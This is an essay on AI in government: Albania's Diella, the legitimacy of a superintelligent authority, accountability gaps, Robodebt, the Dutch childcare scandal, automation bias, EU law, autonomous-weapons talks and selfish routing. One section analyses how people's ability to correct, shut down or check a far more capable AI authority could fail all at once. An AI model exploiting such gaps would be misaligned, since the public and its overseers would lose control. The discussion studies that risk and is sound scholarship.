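A story in the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and debate, describes a majority that overrules someone who is right. The sages disagree about whether a type of oven known as the oven of Akhnai can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says that it cannot, but his arguments fail to persuade the others, so he calls on miracles to prove his case. A carob tree moves, a stream flows backwards and the walls of the study house begin to lean. Then a voice from heaven declares that he is right about the law. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven". Another rabbi explains that God has already given the people the Torah, under which they must follow the majority. God is later said to have laughed and admitted that his children had defeated him.

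Rabbi Eliezer has the best possible evidence of superior knowledge, yet many readers side with the majority. The sages claim the right to decide without claiming to know more than heaven, and they rely on a law that heaven gave them. Similarly, a city might adopt a system that gave residents infallible advice while its charter left the decision to them.

The story supports this conclusion only for some kinds of decision. The majority's ruling may help to determine what ritual law requires, but it could not have determined whether the leaning walls were about to collapse. If the voice had warned the sages of a collapse, they should have left instead of staying to vote on it. The sages were also a small group of learned men, so the story doesn't really show ordinary people overruling an expert. Disasters follow after the majority excommunicates Rabbi Eliezer, which suggests that a right to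 overrule someone does not include a right to cast him out.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella, meaning "sun", to fight corruption in public contracts. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. Rama argued for the AI minister on instrumental grounds. *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports that he told the New York Times that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals, whereas people in a "country of cousins" find it hard to deal with one another completely fairly.

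Diella has no ministerial power of its own in law. The German broadcaster DW reports that Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. The official decree did not list Diella as a minister and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) adds that no specific person is legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The two reports are compatible, since responsibility for running a system need not include legal responsibility for each contract it awards.

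Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. On 8 October 2026 it refused by a majority, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the provisions had no constitutional effect of their own to review. Diella seems to have kept the title largely because it has no legal effect. The court also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability.

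Diella's practical role is also smaller than its title suggests. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that officials will not leave procurement entirely to Diella. In September 2026, ABC Color cited an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

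Diella helps people obtain documents. In version 4.0, they can ask for what they need in ordinary language, and the software opens the right service and helps complete the forms. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports about 20,000 interactions a day, a figure taken from a promotional video featuring the avatar. The video also presents a plan to centralise procurement. At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama said that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). On this evidence, Diella assists people, but nobody has shown that it decides who gets a contract.

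The episode also shows why it matters who builds and runs a system, since its managers can have friends and cousins to favour even if the system has none. Prosecutors allege that officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed and manages Diella, rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director is among those charged. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this.

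Voters did not clearly authorise Diella's appointment. Rama won the 2025 election on a promise to take Albania into the European Union by 2030. A commentary published by European Western Balkans (2025) objected that he then appointed Diella without a constitutional basis or a public debate, in a country with no independent watchdog to examine how the AI works. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed to their use only for an assistant on the online portal. She is suing for €1 million, and in early 2026 a court refused to suspend Diella but allowed her case to continue.

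### Public acceptance

Surveys can measure whether the public regards AI decisions as legitimate, but they cannot establish whether those decisions are legitimate, because people may accept a system that has no right to rule them or reject one that does. Subjects have adored kings, for example, and residents might reject a sound traffic system because they wrongly believed that it caused accidents.

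Bertsou and colleagues study these attitudes in their work on public services, with particular attention to trust, fairness and human oversight. Pournaras and colleagues introduce that work. In experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, people delegated decisions to an AI more readily than to another person. This is only indirect evidence about government, because the participants could keep the decision for themselves, whereas a parent waiting for a school place cannot.

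A better test would describe the same refusal of a school place to several randomly chosen groups, but tell each group that the decision was made by either an official, an AI system, or an official advised by an AI system. Other groups would read about a child who got the place, so that researchers could separate dislike of the decision-maker from disappointment at the decision.

### When the ruler is far more capable

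*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that theories of legitimacy have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow the justification for political power in John Rawls's theory, recognise arbitrary interference in Philip Pettit's, and judge an authority's record in Joseph Raz's. It is doubtful that they could do any of these things if their ruler were vastly more capable than they are.

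The paper tests the assumption with six conditions that an AI authority would have to meet. The authority must be legitimate and accountable, and people must be able to correct it or shut it down. It must not dominate them, it must stay within a limited remit, and the arrangement must hold up under stress. The paper applies these conditions first to existing expert bodies, whose advantage in knowledge is limited, and then to a hypothetical superintelligent authority with a restricted role.

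The superintelligent authority fails four of the six for structural reasons. Better institutions might keep it within its remit and make the arrangement more resilient. The paper identifies no such remedy for the other two failures: citizens could not follow the authority's reasons, and a permanent gap in ability would leave them dominated. It concludes that these problems need new moral and political theory.

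It also finds that safeguards that now work independently would begin to fail together. Today, if judges cannot follow a central bank's economic model, legislators can still narrow the bank's mandate and journalists can still report that prices are rising. With a superintelligent authority, all three would depend on the same ability to work out what the authority was doing, and if people lost that ability, they would lose all three checks at once.

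The six conditions are demanding, and the paper grants that existing institutions do not meet them perfectly, so an AI authority that failed some of them would not necessarily be worse than what people have now. The size of the gap in ability also matters less where results are easy to check. A novice who cannot follow a chess program's reasoning can still see who won, and residents can count road deaths however the traffic system works. They have no comparable way to check a budget, so a much smaller gap in ability would cause trouble there.

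The paper finds that an AI authority is most acceptable under fiduciary theory, which compares government to a trustee. People need not choose their trustee or understand its reasoning, but it must act in their interests and they must be able to remove it. If nobody representing them could read the trustee's accounts, they would have little idea when to remove it.

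## Accountability and meaningful human control

A trustee has to answer to someone, because a beneficiary or a court can demand his accounts, question him about them and remove him. When an AI system flags an honest benefit claimant for fraud, it is less obvious who has to answer for the mistake, and to whom.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often call a public body accountable when they mean that it is open, honest or well run. The consequences can be formal, like a fine,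 or informal, like a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman who exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

A council that publishes its software's code is transparent, but nobody has held it to account until a forum examines the code and demands a justification. Consulting parents before buying an admissions system lets them participate, which may help to make the system legitimate. Accountability comes later, when the council must justify what the system did. Bovens also says consequences must be possible, even if they aren't always imposed. Without that possibility, an official who appears before a committee is only supplying information.

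Software is poorly suited to the role of the actor in an accountability relationship. It may produce an explanation, but it has no career to lose and no money to pay. Albania's prime minister praised Diella because technology does not fear reprisals. This helps against corruption, but it also leaves a forum with no way to threaten the software, so a claimant who wants an answer has to find a person or an organisation behind it.

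### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. People usually divide responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. If a man uses a candle properly and burns his house down, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The operator has control because he knows what to expect, either from the operating manual or, with candles, from common knowledge.

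A machine that keeps learning after it is sold disrupts this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to passenger flow, and one of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great cost to his company. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody could have predicted the delay. The building's owner did not choose the delay. Nor need it be the result of bad engineering, since a system that learns by trial and error must make some errors. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it. He thinks that giving up such machines is not realistic.

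The obvious reply is that people can be responsible for relying on something they could not control. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he did not choose which child. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter. For a council it is usually the main matter, because a claimant wants to know why the council let a system it could not predict decide whom to investigate.

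This reply narrows the gap but does not close it. Suppose the council tested the system carefully, monitored it and warned claimants about its limits, and it still made a mistake that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. There may be nobody to blame. But the council can still be accountable for the mistake and have to explain it, compensate the claimant and correct the fault, much as an insurer pays for storm damage that nobody caused.

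### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human operator who had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

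One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to release pressure, as designed, but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The automatic safety system turned on extra pumps. The operators thought there was too much water and shut the pumps off, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error.

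The operators did make the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so their inference was wrong. Elish adds that managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had cut corners on testing valves to save time and money. The operators' part in the accident was the easiest to see because they were the last people to touch the controls.

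Another of her cases is the Uber test car that was driving itself when it killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. Federal investigators found failings in the software and in how Uber ran its tests. Prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may well have deserved some blame, since there was evidence that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her to monitor a car that rarely required intervention, a task people do badly, and prosecuting her did nothing to correct that problem.

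An investigator in the benefits office could end up in the same position. If the council requires her to sign off every flag and gives her ninety seconds for each, she will be answerable for mistakes she had little time to catch.

### From weapons to a general theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics fear that these weapons will be unable to tell civilians from fighters. Some also think it wrong in principle to let a machine decide whom to kill, and many doubt that anyone could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that a machine committed. The campaign group Article 36 responded to these worries with the principle that humans must remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Many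 governments and scholars liked the principle, but they had no detailed account of what it meant.

Some writers held that a person must decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. Others replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper procedures, such as NATO's, when they choose the target and the weapon. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that neither answer is sufficient. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has very little control. A commander far from the strike can have more control than that soldier, but only if she understands how the weapon will behave, and official procedures do not guarantee that she will.

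For their own account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls her action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is her own. A man with agoraphobia may know that he ought to help someone injured in the street but be unable to go outside, because his phobia does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed woman may respond well to reasons that are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

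The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They test this by asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. In a well-known case, engineers trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A benefits system tracks overpayment if it would have flagged a claimant had she received too much, and would not have flagged her had she received the right amount. No system passes this test every time, so someone must decide how reliable it needs to be. The system must also respond to changes in people's reasons. If the council decides to stop pursuing very small overpayments, the system should stop flagging them.

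Their tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and how it may affect people, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. It is not enough for two people to understand one of these things each. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though the two groups together had the required understanding.

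Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, a manager who bought a system without checking whether her staff could question its output may be responsible if, a year later, they cannot catch its errors.

These conditions are a better test than whether a person is in the loop, and engineers can design for them by training the staff who use a system or simplifying its surroundings. For example, a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

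However, the conditions establish less than the word "meaningful" suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, because the weapon responds to her reasons and she can answer for it. Her control makes her responsible for the crime but does not make the attack lawful. People who agree on the definition can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Tracing requires only that somebody could answer, and does not ensure that anyone questions that person, so Bovens's forum is still needed.

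### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the difference between having people who could be held to account and actually holding them to account. From 2015 to 2019, it demanded money from people who had received welfare payments. Those payments depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual earnings. Robodebt spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

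Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she claims benefits and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her wages over the 26 fortnights of the financial year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she wrongly appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight while she was on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation points out that Australian governments had spent decades changing the benefit rules to encourage people to take casual and part-time work, where earnings vary.

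The scheme also reduced the role of officials who might have noticed errors. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), the department did nothing to investigate discrepancies before demanding that recipients explain them. A lawyer quoted by the Australian legal magazine LSJ said this effectively shifted the burden of proof to recipients. People without old payslips could find it very hard to show that they owed nothing, and some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe.

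*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of those people for almost A$752 million. JURIST's figure of 470,000 is higher because it counts debts, and one person could have several.

Robodebt failed the tracking condition for the same reason as the program that looked for snow. It responded to a person's annual income, but the law made her entitlement depend on her fortnightly income. The department was supposed to be applying social security law, and saving money is not a reason to collect a debt that does not exist. A defender might still say that the scheme tracked the government's wish to save money very well. If that wish counts as the relevant reason, the government had control of a system that served a bad purpose.

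Matthias's argument does not apply to Robodebt, because the system did not learn. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of it as a system of business rules that was "extremely rigid". It applied the rules its designers had set, and anyone could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence to the commission that bureaucrats had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Tracing was therefore possible, since some people understood the scheme or could easily have done so.

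Accountability still came slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with its victims and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The commission then questioned 115 witnesses in public and reported its findings in 2023. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which sets out the government's response, quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

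Other bodies were responsible for any consequences for individuals. The commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided not to investigate them. After more than 1,200 complaints, the anti-corruption commission's inspector examined how it had reached that decision. Sorensen's *Mistake or misconduct?* reports that the inspector found its head had engaged in officer misconduct by staying closely involved after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six. A deputy then reinvestigated, heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report. Independent Australia's commentary *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects to the secrecy. Private hearings can protect reputations and later trials, but they also prevent the people who received the false debts from hearing the questions or judging the answers for themselves.

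### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefit claims. Early official estimates were about 26,000, and later ones are higher. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to identify new ones that were likely to be wrong. Amnesty International described the model in a 2021 report, *Xenophobic Machines*. The risk score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no information about why the model had scored them so highly.

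Nationality was as irrelevant here as the snow, because a parent's passport does not show whether she has filled in a form correctly. Tracing was weaker than in the Australian case. The officials who reviewed the applications could not understand the scores, so they were poorly placed to answer for them, although the people who chose the factors could have answered for that choice.

The model did not cause all of the harm, however. The authority took an all-or-nothing approach to recovery, based on how officials and judges read the law. A parent who could not document a small part of her own contribution to the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. If the authority had chosen files at random, it would have accused different parents, but its demands would have been just as ruinous.

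Forums existed throughout, and many parents appealed, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict approach until October 2019. A right of appeal gives little protection when the forum shares the assumptions of the actor it is judging. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and criticised the courts and parliament as well as ministers. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, which is formally a severe consequence, but a general election was only two months away and the same prime minister led the next government.

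### Whether a human reviewer supplies control

Governments often try to reassure people about automation by promising that a person will check the results. When critics compared the Australian disability agency's automated assessments to Robodebt and called them "Roboplanning", the responsible minister rejected the comparison. He said that the agency kept a human in the loop and that its staff could change people's plans by hand, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. This does distinguish the agency's system from Robodebt, but the Dutch authority also had human reviewers.

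Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than she introduces. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, corrects 20 percent of the errors and mistakenly overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions. She fixes 40 errors, which leaves 160, but introduces 98 new ones by overturning correct decisions. The total is then 258, compared with 200 without review.

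In general, if a system makes *N* decisions of which *E* are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, the number of errors afterwards is

*E*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*)*f*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *cE* is greater than (*N* − *E*)*f*. In the example, a reviewer who overturns 1 percent of the correct decisions must catch more than 49 percent of the errors to lower the total. This is harder when the system is more accurate. If only 50 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, she would create about 100 new errors, and the total would rise even if she caught all 50.

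The calculation treats all errors as equal, which they rarely are. If each of the 40 errors she corrected would have left a family without money for food, and each of the 98 she created meant a small overpayment, her work might do far more good than harm. But a council can make that argument only if it knows what kinds of error its reviewers correct and create, and few organisations measure this.

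Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers catch many errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid, either by following its bad advice or by failing to notice what it missed. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent.

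Training may not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already had 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a chatbot scored about 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 percent, even though they were free to ignore it. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in this trial, but reviewers may become less alert to mistakes as they become rarer.

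The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. People who were better than the AI tended to gain from the combination, probably because they could tell when to trust it. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

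However, people with AI did better on average than people without it. If a council's investigators now choose claims unaided, a system that advises them will therefore probably improve their choices. But if the council already has a system that outperforms its investigators, it cannot assume that their review will improve the results further.

In 2022, after examining 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, the scholar Ben Green reached the harsher conclusion that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and lets agencies and their suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff, which would turn Elish's moral crumple zone into official policy. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence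 that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

His proposal rightly puts the burden on the council, which can test its reviewers much more easily than a claimant can. It could add known mistakes to their queue and count how many they catch. Australia's royal commission similarly recommended that agencies explain in plain language how an automated process works, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. iTnews reports that it also called for a body to review automated decisions. An expert who had seen Robodebt's formula would not have needed to check hundreds of thousands of debts one at a time.

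Individual review can still be useful, but much of its value comes from looking at the right cases and having new information about them. In the example with 200 errors, suppose the council reviews only the 400 decisions that people appeal, of which 120 are wrong. Using payslips and letters, the reviewer corrects 60 percent of these errors and mistakenly overturns 5 percent of the 280 correct decisions. She removes 72 errors and adds 14, so the total falls to 142. This works only if people who have been wronged appeal, and the most vulnerable often don't.

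Human reviewers also need to judge when to make exceptions, as well as check accuracy. An opinion article in The National, about plans for government work in Abu Dhabi, describes a hypothetical caseworker whose system recommends refusing a request because the applicant missed a deadline. The applicant had been in hospital. The system has applied the policy correctly, and the caseworker, used to accepting its recommendations, accepts this one too. Better prediction would not have helped, because someone needed to decide whether to make an exception.

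The article recommends making a named person responsible for the outcome of every important decision, so that residents know whom to ask to reconsider it. This is sensible if that person has the time, information and authority to change the result. If she has none of these, the council has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Matthias identified a further limit in 2004, when discussing a program that diagnosed lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He wrote that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. This is too strong, since checking a result can be faster than starting from scratch, but it is true of any system that a council buys because it cannot afford enough people to look at the cases properly.

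### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, has applied since 2018. Even where a contract or a person's consent permits a fully automated decision with significant effects, the organisation must at least let that person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

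An organisation could try to avoid all this by having a person give final approval. The SCHUFA ruling makes that harder, because a score itself counts as the decision if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it. If a city's investigators opened every flagged claim, the flag itself might therefore count as an automated decision. It would still be arguable whether an investigation affects a claimant significantly enough if her payments continue in the meantime. In 2025, the CJEU held in another case that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh its interest in secrecy against the interests of the person seeking the explanation.

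Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected, while Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

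These duties are close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, particularly tracing. Their weakness is that a system can have a stop button, and a warning about automation bias in its manual, even if no one has shown that overseers in a busy office catch errors. Green's objection would still apply to a system that met every requirement on paper.

The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The list covers systems that assign pupils to schools or assess people's entitlement to essential public benefits, as well as safety components in road traffic management. It does not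 include setting a city's budget, though that may be the hardest of the city's four decisions to check.

Robodebt might not have been covered by Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's arithmetic did only that. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, because a decision can be fully automated without AI. Preventing another Robodebt would therefore require regulating automated decisions as well as AI.

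### The weapons talks

Governments have made less progress on autonomous weapons, which started the debate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, after more than ten years of expert discussions. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. An expert group had already prepared "elements for an instrument" as a possible basis. The campaigners blamed the stalemate mainly on the convention's practice of deciding by consensus, which some states had used to block progress.

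Anews reports that the conference gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the extension a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

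The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would remove one source of the responsibility gap, because a commander cannot properly answer for an attack whose effects nobody could have foreseen. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote. That is most of the world's governments, but under a consensus rule a few opponents can block an agreement.

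## Why free choices can add up to a worse result for all

A government that would welcome a world without autonomous weapons may still build them because it expects its rivals to. If every government reasons this way, each makes a sensible choice but all of them end up less safe. Supporters of global optimisation find the same pattern in traffic, fishing and business, and see this as a reason to let one system choose for everyone. Their argument applies even if everyone chooses perfectly for themselves, so it doesn't depend on the system knowing better than people what is good for them.

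### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou gave a simple example in 1920. In one version of it, 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre every morning by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them use it and 60 if they all do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is quicker unless everybody is on it. So all 1,000 drivers take it, and their journeys each take an hour. If *x* is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average journey in minutes is 60(1 − *x*) + 60*x*², which is lowest when *x* is one half.

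| Share on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Minutes on the wide road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | 60 | 48.75 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 75% | 45 | 60 | 48.75 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The price of anarchy is the total cost when people choose for themselves, divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later.

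Nobody has a longer journey under the best split than under free choice, but the split will not last by itself. The 500 drivers on the wide road can see the others arriving in half the time, and any one of them would save almost 30 minutes by switching. One more car on the narrow road delays each driver there by less than four seconds, but across 500 drivers this adds up to 30 minutes, so the first driver to switch delays the others by about as much in total as she saves. Later switches add more delay than they save. The last driver to leave the wide road saves nothing and delays the other 999 by about an hour in total. In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) give the standard explanation that drivers do not bear the delays they impose on one another.

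### Tolls instead of commands

A council could order half the drivers onto the wide road, perhaps alternating by number plate so that everyone averaged 45 minutes over a fortnight. But the order would apply equally to someone rushing to hospital and someone going to buy shoes.

A toll can produce the same split and leave the choice to the drivers. Suppose the council charges a toll on the narrow road that each driver dislikes as much as 30 minutes of driving. Taking the narrow road is then as bad as driving for 60*x* + 30 minutes, which equals the wide road's 60 when half the drivers take the narrow road. If more than half do, the wide road becomes the better choice and some drivers switch back.

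The right toll equals the delay that one more driver causes the others at the best split. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, give the general rule, which they credit to earlier researchers. If a road takes ℓ(*x*) minutes when it carries traffic *x*, an extra driver spends ℓ(*x*) minutes on it and adds a total of *x*ℓ′(*x*) minutes to the other drivers' journeys. Under fairly mild conditions, drivers who had to count both terms would settle into the best pattern without instructions. On the narrow road, the second term at the best split is ½ × 60, or 30 minutes.

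The toll reduces the traffic jam but does not by itself make any driver better off. Drivers on the wide road still take an hour, and those on the narrow road take half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half. The drivers gain only if the council uses the revenue to benefit them. If it shares the money equally among all 1,000, for example, each gains the equivalent of 15 minutes.

Real drivers also differ in how much they can pay. With a £5 toll, a lawyer might take the narrow road every day and a cleaner might never take it. A driver rushing to hospital can buy a quick journey if she has £5. So a toll leaves people freer than an order does, but it gives richer people more freedom than poorer people, and an equal rebate only partly corrects this. The council could set the toll without asking where anyone was going, but it would need to know how quickly the road clogs up.

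*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that making roads slower can sometimes reduce total travel time without charging drivers. For example, if a traffic light added half an hour to the narrow road whenever more than half the drivers tried to use it, nobody would gain by leaving the wide road. This method can bring Pigou's network to its best split. For two parallel roads in general, the best ratio it can guarantee is about 1.19 instead of 4/3, partly because time lost to delays can't be given back to drivers, as toll money can.

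### How much free choice can cost

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that a whole city cannot do far worse than two roads if the travel time on every road is a fixed number of minutes plus an amount proportional to the traffic. The price of anarchy is then never more than 4/3, however many roads, starting points and destinations there are. They also assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, that drivers know the travel times and take the quickest route, that traffic has settled into a steady pattern, and that the same number of people travel whatever the delays.

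Pigou's roads illustrate the proof. With only half the drivers, the best plan sends all 500 down the narrow road for 30 minutes each, or 15,000 minutes in total. This is a quarter of the 60,000 minutes that all 1,000 drivers spend under free choice. Each further driver adds at least 60 minutes to the total, by either spending an hour on the wide road or spending half an hour on the narrow one and delaying the other drivers by a combined half hour. The second 500 drivers therefore add at least 30,000 minutes, so no plan for all 1,000 can take less than 45,000. Roughgarden and Tardos show that in every network of this kind, the first half of the traffic takes at least a quarter of the free-choice total time, and the second half adds at least 50% of that total.

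The bound fails for roads that run freely until they are nearly full and then jam. Suppose the narrow road took 60*x*¹⁰ minutes. Drivers choosing freely would still all take it and spend an hour on it. But if 21 percent of drivers took the wide road, the other 79 percent would arrive in about five and a half minutes. The average would fall to about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. It can grow without limit as the curve gets steeper. The best plan for such roads is also much less equal, since a fifth of the drivers would travel eleven times as long as everyone else.

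Roughgarden and Tardos give a weaker guarantee for these cases. If more traffic never makes a road faster, drivers who choose their own routes never spend more total time travelling than twice as many drivers would under the best possible plan.

*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports an estimated upper bound on the price of anarchy in Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22. Even at the top of that range, perfect routing would cut total driving time by at most about 18 percent. That would be a useful saving, but it is much smaller than the theory allows.

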